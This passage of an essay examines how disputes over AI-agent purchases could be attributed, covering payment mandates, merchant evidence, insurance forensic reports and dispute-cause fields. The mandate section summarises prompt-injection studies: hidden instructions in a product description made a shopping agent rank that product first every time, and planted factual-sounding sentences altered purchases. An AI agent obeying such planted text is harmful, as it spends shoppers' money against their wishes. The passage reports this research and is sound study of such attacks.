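Even so, the category could reveal a lot, because American Express would know which registered agent made each purchase. It is often the issuer, network and acquirer at once, so the information passes through fewer companies. A sudden rise in claims about one agent would be easy to see. The company also plans to check each purchase against the customer's limits before the agent pays, according to Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026). That might stop the order for a hundred bottles, but American Express would have to count blocked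 orders to keep the agent's mistakes in the figures.

The promise probably cost little when the company made it. Luke Gebb, the executive in charge, said there had probably been "as many press releases" about agent shopping as transactions (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). Asked about the cost of covering errors, Gebb said that agents would improve and that confident customers would bring more business. American Express has kept the right to change the terms at any time and may do so if claims become expensive.

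### What a signed mandate proves

A mandate is one way to give a card company a record of the user's intent that it can trust. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) describes the three mandates used in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). The agent first turns the user's request into an intent mandate. After it finds a product, a cart mandate lists the item, price and delivery details. A payment mandate then authorizes the payment. In the version tested, the user approves each step, and digital signatures would reveal any later change.

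Comparing the mandates can narrow down where an error happened. If the intent mandate lists filter RF-210B and the cart mandate lists RF-210, the B disappeared while the agent was shopping. If the B is already missing from the intent mandate, the agent probably lost it while writing down the request, and the user didn't notice. A bank could compare the mandates without reading any logs, but it couldn't tell whether the model dropped the letter or a search tool cut it off.

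Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, announced in March 2026, links the shopper's identity, instructions and the outcome in one tamper-resistant record, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps a shop confirm that it is dealing with a recognised agent and not an unknown bot, so an investigator knows whose logs to ask for.

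A mandate can also last for months. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a shopper who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The fourth purchase may exceed the limit even though it looks fine by itself. EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has proposed a shared service where companies could look up what the shopper authorized and how much of it the agent has used. Merchants, banks and networks don't routinely exchange this information now, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The proposal is a draft framework, and detailed specifications would come later.

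None of these records shows why the agent chose one product over another. Debi and colleagues built a shopping agent that used AP2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, then asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten ordinary trials, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. They then hid instructions in one product's description telling the agent to always rank that product first, and it did so in all ten trials. Every signature would still have been valid, because the manipulation happened before anyone signed. The experiment was small and used one older model. It also measured rankings, not completed purchases, and a user who read the cart carefully might have rejected the shoes.

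Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond that model and beyond obvious commands. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tested the effect of adding one factual-sounding sentence to a product description, such as a seller's claim that refrigerators of a certain type need a filter with a carbon seal. The sentence gives no order and contradicts nothing the shopper said, but it can change what the agent buys. The attack worked on all seventeen Google model versions tested, while a model from another company largely resisted it. This suggests that the model developer should fix the problem, since AP2's maintainers can't change how a model reasons.

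*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, recommends attaching more of the agent's working material, such as tool results, to the signed record. An investigator could then find the suspicious sentence about carbon seals, but would still have to judge whether it changed the agent's choice, perhaps by rerunning the search without it.

### What the shop displayed

An agent's log is only one party's account of what was on the shop's page. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested what merchants' websites would let anyone prove afterwards. In September 2026, the researchers visited the websites of an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service, each with a specific task, such as booking a room within a fixed budget.

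None of the four sites published enough information to confirm that the purchase met every condition. The resort's nightly rate included a mandatory charge, but the page didn't mention tax, so an agent couldn't tell whether the stay fitted the budget. If the agent booked anyway and the total exceeded the budget, the bank would probably see an agent that had overspent. The missing tax information would be part of the cause, and the resort could add it.

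The researchers also graded the evidence that could support each term in a dispute:

| Evidence | What it can prove |
|---|---|
| The agent's own record | The agent reported seeing these terms |
| An offer signed by the merchant | The merchant committed to these terms |
| A copy of the page made by an independent witness | The merchant displayed these terms at a certain time |
| The payment processor's record | The amount, seller, time and payment status |

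Before purchase, everything the tests could establish rested on the agent's own record. The tests stopped before checkout, so they didn't measure how much a confirmation email or a signed checkout would add. AP2 requires merchants to sign the checkouts they offer, which would help where merchants adopt the protocol.

Four merchants are too few to represent online shopping, and an AI assistant that had helped write the criteria also judged the results. A second, larger assessment used fixed rules to check 330 merchants, nearly all retailers. The total price could be worked out at only 18 of them, and missing tax information was the most common obstacle. The number is low partly because the rules did not let an agent look up a published tax rate. The researchers also have no evidence yet that such gaps cause disputes. Still, an investigator who finds that an agent exceeded its budget should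 check what the merchant had published before blaming the model.

### Forensic reports for large insurance claims

Nobody will investigate every wrong filter, but an insurer about to pay $1 million can reasonably ask what happened. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require "structured forensic reports as a condition of a major claim settlement". They also want insurers to approve specialist firms in advance and to train claims staff to understand AI. Industry bodies would write standard templates, and reinsurers, which insure other insurers, would promote a common set of categories.

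A useful report on the gym's deleted database would identify the agent and model version, the instruction, the agent's permissions and the command that deleted the records. It would also give the most likely cause and list anything the investigator couldn't establish. An adjuster normally needs much less information to decide how much the gym lost.

The cost of a report limits where the idea makes sense. A $15,000 report, for example, would cost half as much as a $30,000 claim but only 1.5% as much as a $1 million one. If one faulty update deleted the databases of 40 gyms, a single report could cover all of them for $375 each. The insurer would first have to notice that the claims were connected, which is easier if it knows which agent and version each one involves.

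Making payment depend on a report would give companies a strong reason to produce one, which would partly counter the legal caution that keeps findings about cyberattacks out of writing. A company's lawyers might still advise it to describe the cause as vaguely as the insurer would accept.

Trout and colleagues also recommend that policies exclude losses from failures in the developer's model, which creates a bigger difficulty. Under such a policy, the company would want the report to blame its settings, which the policy covers, and the insurer would want it to blame the model. The person who writes the report therefore shouldn't work for either side alone. It would be better still if the insurance payout depended on delivering an honest report and not on its conclusion, but that would mean giving up the exclusion.

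The lead author's employer insures AI, so it would benefit from data that other companies pay to produce. That is a reason to ask who will have access to the reports. If only one insurer sees them, it will price its policies more accurately, but the developer may never learn about the fault.

### An agent flag and a cause field

Small purchases need a much cheaper method. A payment could carry a flag showing that an agent took part, and the bank would keep its current reason codes. EMVCo has said it may consider such "Agentic Transaction Indicators" in future publications, but the current draft does not include them.

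The agent platform or card network should set the flag at the time of payment, because a shopper might forget to mention the agent or have a reason not to. Flagging every agent payment, not just the disputed ones, would also provide the total number of agent orders, which is needed to calculate a dispute rate.

A yes-or-no flag would not show whether an agent only recommended a product, paid after the shopper approved the cart, or paid by itself within set limits. Three values plus "unknown" would record this at little extra cost. The flag should also identify the agent and its version, so that someone can connect a rise in disputes to a particular release.

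The cause would go in a separate field, which starts as "not investigated". The bank would decide who pays in the usual way, and someone with access to the logs could fill in the cause weeks later. The options might follow Ezell and colleagues' categories of system, contextual and cognitive factors, plus options for a change of mind and for causes that nobody could determine. The field should allow more than one cause, since a shop's missing tax information and an agent's poor guess can both contribute to the same overspend.

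The agent platform is usually best placed to fill in this field, but it may prefer to blame the shopper. Bank staff have less reason to be biased but much less information. Whoever fills it in, the totals will need checking.

### Correcting the totals with a sample

Experts can review a random sample of disputes, ideally with the logs, to estimate how often each label is wrong, and then use those estimates to correct the totals. The measured error rates would replace the guesses in the earlier table of probabilities.

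In an invented example, a card network has 20,000 disputes over agent purchases, each labeled with a provisional cause. Experts review 600 of them, drawn at random from each label, and count how many really involved an agent that misread its instructions.

| Provisional cause | Disputes | Reviewed | Really a misread instruction | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | 3,000 | 100 | 80 | 2,400 |
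| Change of mind | 9,000 | 200 | 60 | 2,700 |
| Wrong listing | 2,000 | 100 | 10 | 200 |
| Undetermined | 6,000 | 200 | 70 | 2,100 |
| Total | 20,000 | 600 | 220 | 7,400 |

Each estimate is the share of misread instructions in the reviewed cases multiplied by the number of disputes with that label. For "change of mind", that is 60 ÷ 200 × 9,000 = 2,700. The provisional labels gave a total of 3,000 misread instructions, but the better estimate is 7,400, with a 95% margin of error of about 740. The developer would learn that misread instructions were more than twice as common as they seemed, and that most of them were labeled "change of mind" or "undetermined".

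If each review took an hour and an expert cost $150 an hour, the sample would cost $90,000, or $4.50 for each of the 20,000 disputes. A network could probably afford that, but a small shop couldn't. The network would also have to repeat the review from time to time, since the error rates would change.

Missing logs would add more uncertainty than the sample size. Suppose the experts find the cause in only 360 of 600 cases, and 180 of those are misread instructions. That is 50% of the cases with a known cause, but the share in the whole sample could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the other 240 were misread instructions, to 70%, if all of them were. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues publish ranges like this with their scores. Two of their results scored 50 out of 100, but the range was 7.5 to 92.5 for one and 45 to 55 for the other, because far more evidence was available for the second.

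Their work also includes a small audit of this kind. An AI model rechecked 192 of the verdicts that their rules had reached about merchants' terms, and agreed with 62%. Agreement was 85% for verdicts that a term was clear enough, but only 28% for verdicts that terms conflicted. Often the rules had treated two parts of one policy as two conflicting policies. Correcting the errors would have moved the average score for terms by only one to three points. No person has checked the disagreements, so this shows how an audit can find a weak category, but not how accurate the corrected verdicts would be.

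### Gaming, privacy and agents left out

If "agent error" brings a refund and "change of mind" doesn't, some shoppers who changed their minds will blame the agent. A signed instruction makes that harder. Platforms could also avoid blame by recording vague intents. If the shopper asks for RF-210B and the agent writes down "a good filter for the fridge", nobody can show from the mandate that the agent bought the wrong filter. Reviewers should therefore compare the mandate with the shopper's own words. A cause field that doesn't affect the refund would also give shoppers less reason to lie than a protection like American Express's, where payment depends on the category.

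Privacy is a serious objection to storing instructions. A request for a pregnancy test or a divorce lawyer reveals far more than the name of a shop and an amount. PYMNTS noted in its report on a November 2026 conference panel that a shopping task could give an agent access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) describes a coalition of global banks that fears agents could expose card details. A reasonable compromise would be for the platform to keep the full instruction and logs for a fixed period and release them only for disputes in the sample, while the bank holds only the flag and the cause. This works only if the platform can't delete the logs once it learns which cases the experts have picked.

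The flag would cost a small merchant almost nothing, since the network could add it. Signed offers and stored copies of pages would be harder for a small merchant to provide. An American Express survey, covered in *American Express unveils playbook for AI-led shopping* (Bacudo, 2026), found that many US businesses are already struggling to keep pace with AI shopping. Companies that host online shops could do most of this work for them. When de Valois-Franklin and colleagues looked for one kind of file that helps agents shop, they found it on 28 sites, 21 of which pointed to the same hosted shopping platform.

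Registration leaves some agents out. According to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026), American Express warned customers in November that an agent signing in with their credentials "may no longer be able to connect". Such rules, like JPMorgan Chase's block on agents, may prevent fraud, but the figures would then describe only approved agents, probably from larger companies. An unregistered agent that still gets through would look like a human shopper.

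Agents may also have a reason not to identify themselves. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues checked 555 merchants' sites and found 105 home pages that neither of their test programs could read. Both programs identified themselves as automated. The researchers didn't test programs that concealed this, so they can't say that identifying as automated caused the failures. But if shops turn away agents that identify themselves, a flag will miss many of the purchases it is meant to count.

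The list of causes can start short and change every year, provided that each record shows which version was used and reviewers regularly read the cases marked "undetermined". This addresses the last objection, that it's too early to choose a list because a fixed one could leave new kinds of failure unclassified, like some of the early AIDS cases that Star described. Waiting for a better list would lose evidence, because platforms delete logs that nobody can recover later. People can add the flag and preserve evidence before anyone understands the failures.

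### A record for one disputed filter

Here is what a record might contain for the shopper whose agent dropped the last letter of a model number. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "The filter doesn't fit" |
| Reason code | Visa 13.3, not as described |
| Result | The shop took back the filter and refunded $40 |
| Agent's role | Chose the filter and paid after the shopper approved the cart |
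| Agent version | Shopping agent, release 8.2 |
| Instruction | "Order a new RF-210B filter" |
| Purchase | One RF-210 filter |
| Cause | The platform's software cut the last letter from the model number before searching (system factor) |
| Contributing cause | The approval screen didn't show the shopper's original request beside the cart |
| Evidence for the cause | The intent mandate has the full number, but the search log doesn't. The same thing happened in 12 other orders with release 8.2 and in none with release 8.1 |
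| Missing evidence | No independent copy of the shop's page |
| Confidence in the cause | High for the missing letter, moderate for the approval screen |
| Who decided | A platform engineer, with an outside reviewer who agreed |
| Date and list version | 23 days after the purchase, cause list version 1 |

The bank could fill in the claim, code and result on the day it closed the dispute, and leave the cause as "not investigated". If the engineer later found that the shop's search page had removed the letter, the entries for cause and confidence would change, but the shopper would keep the refund.
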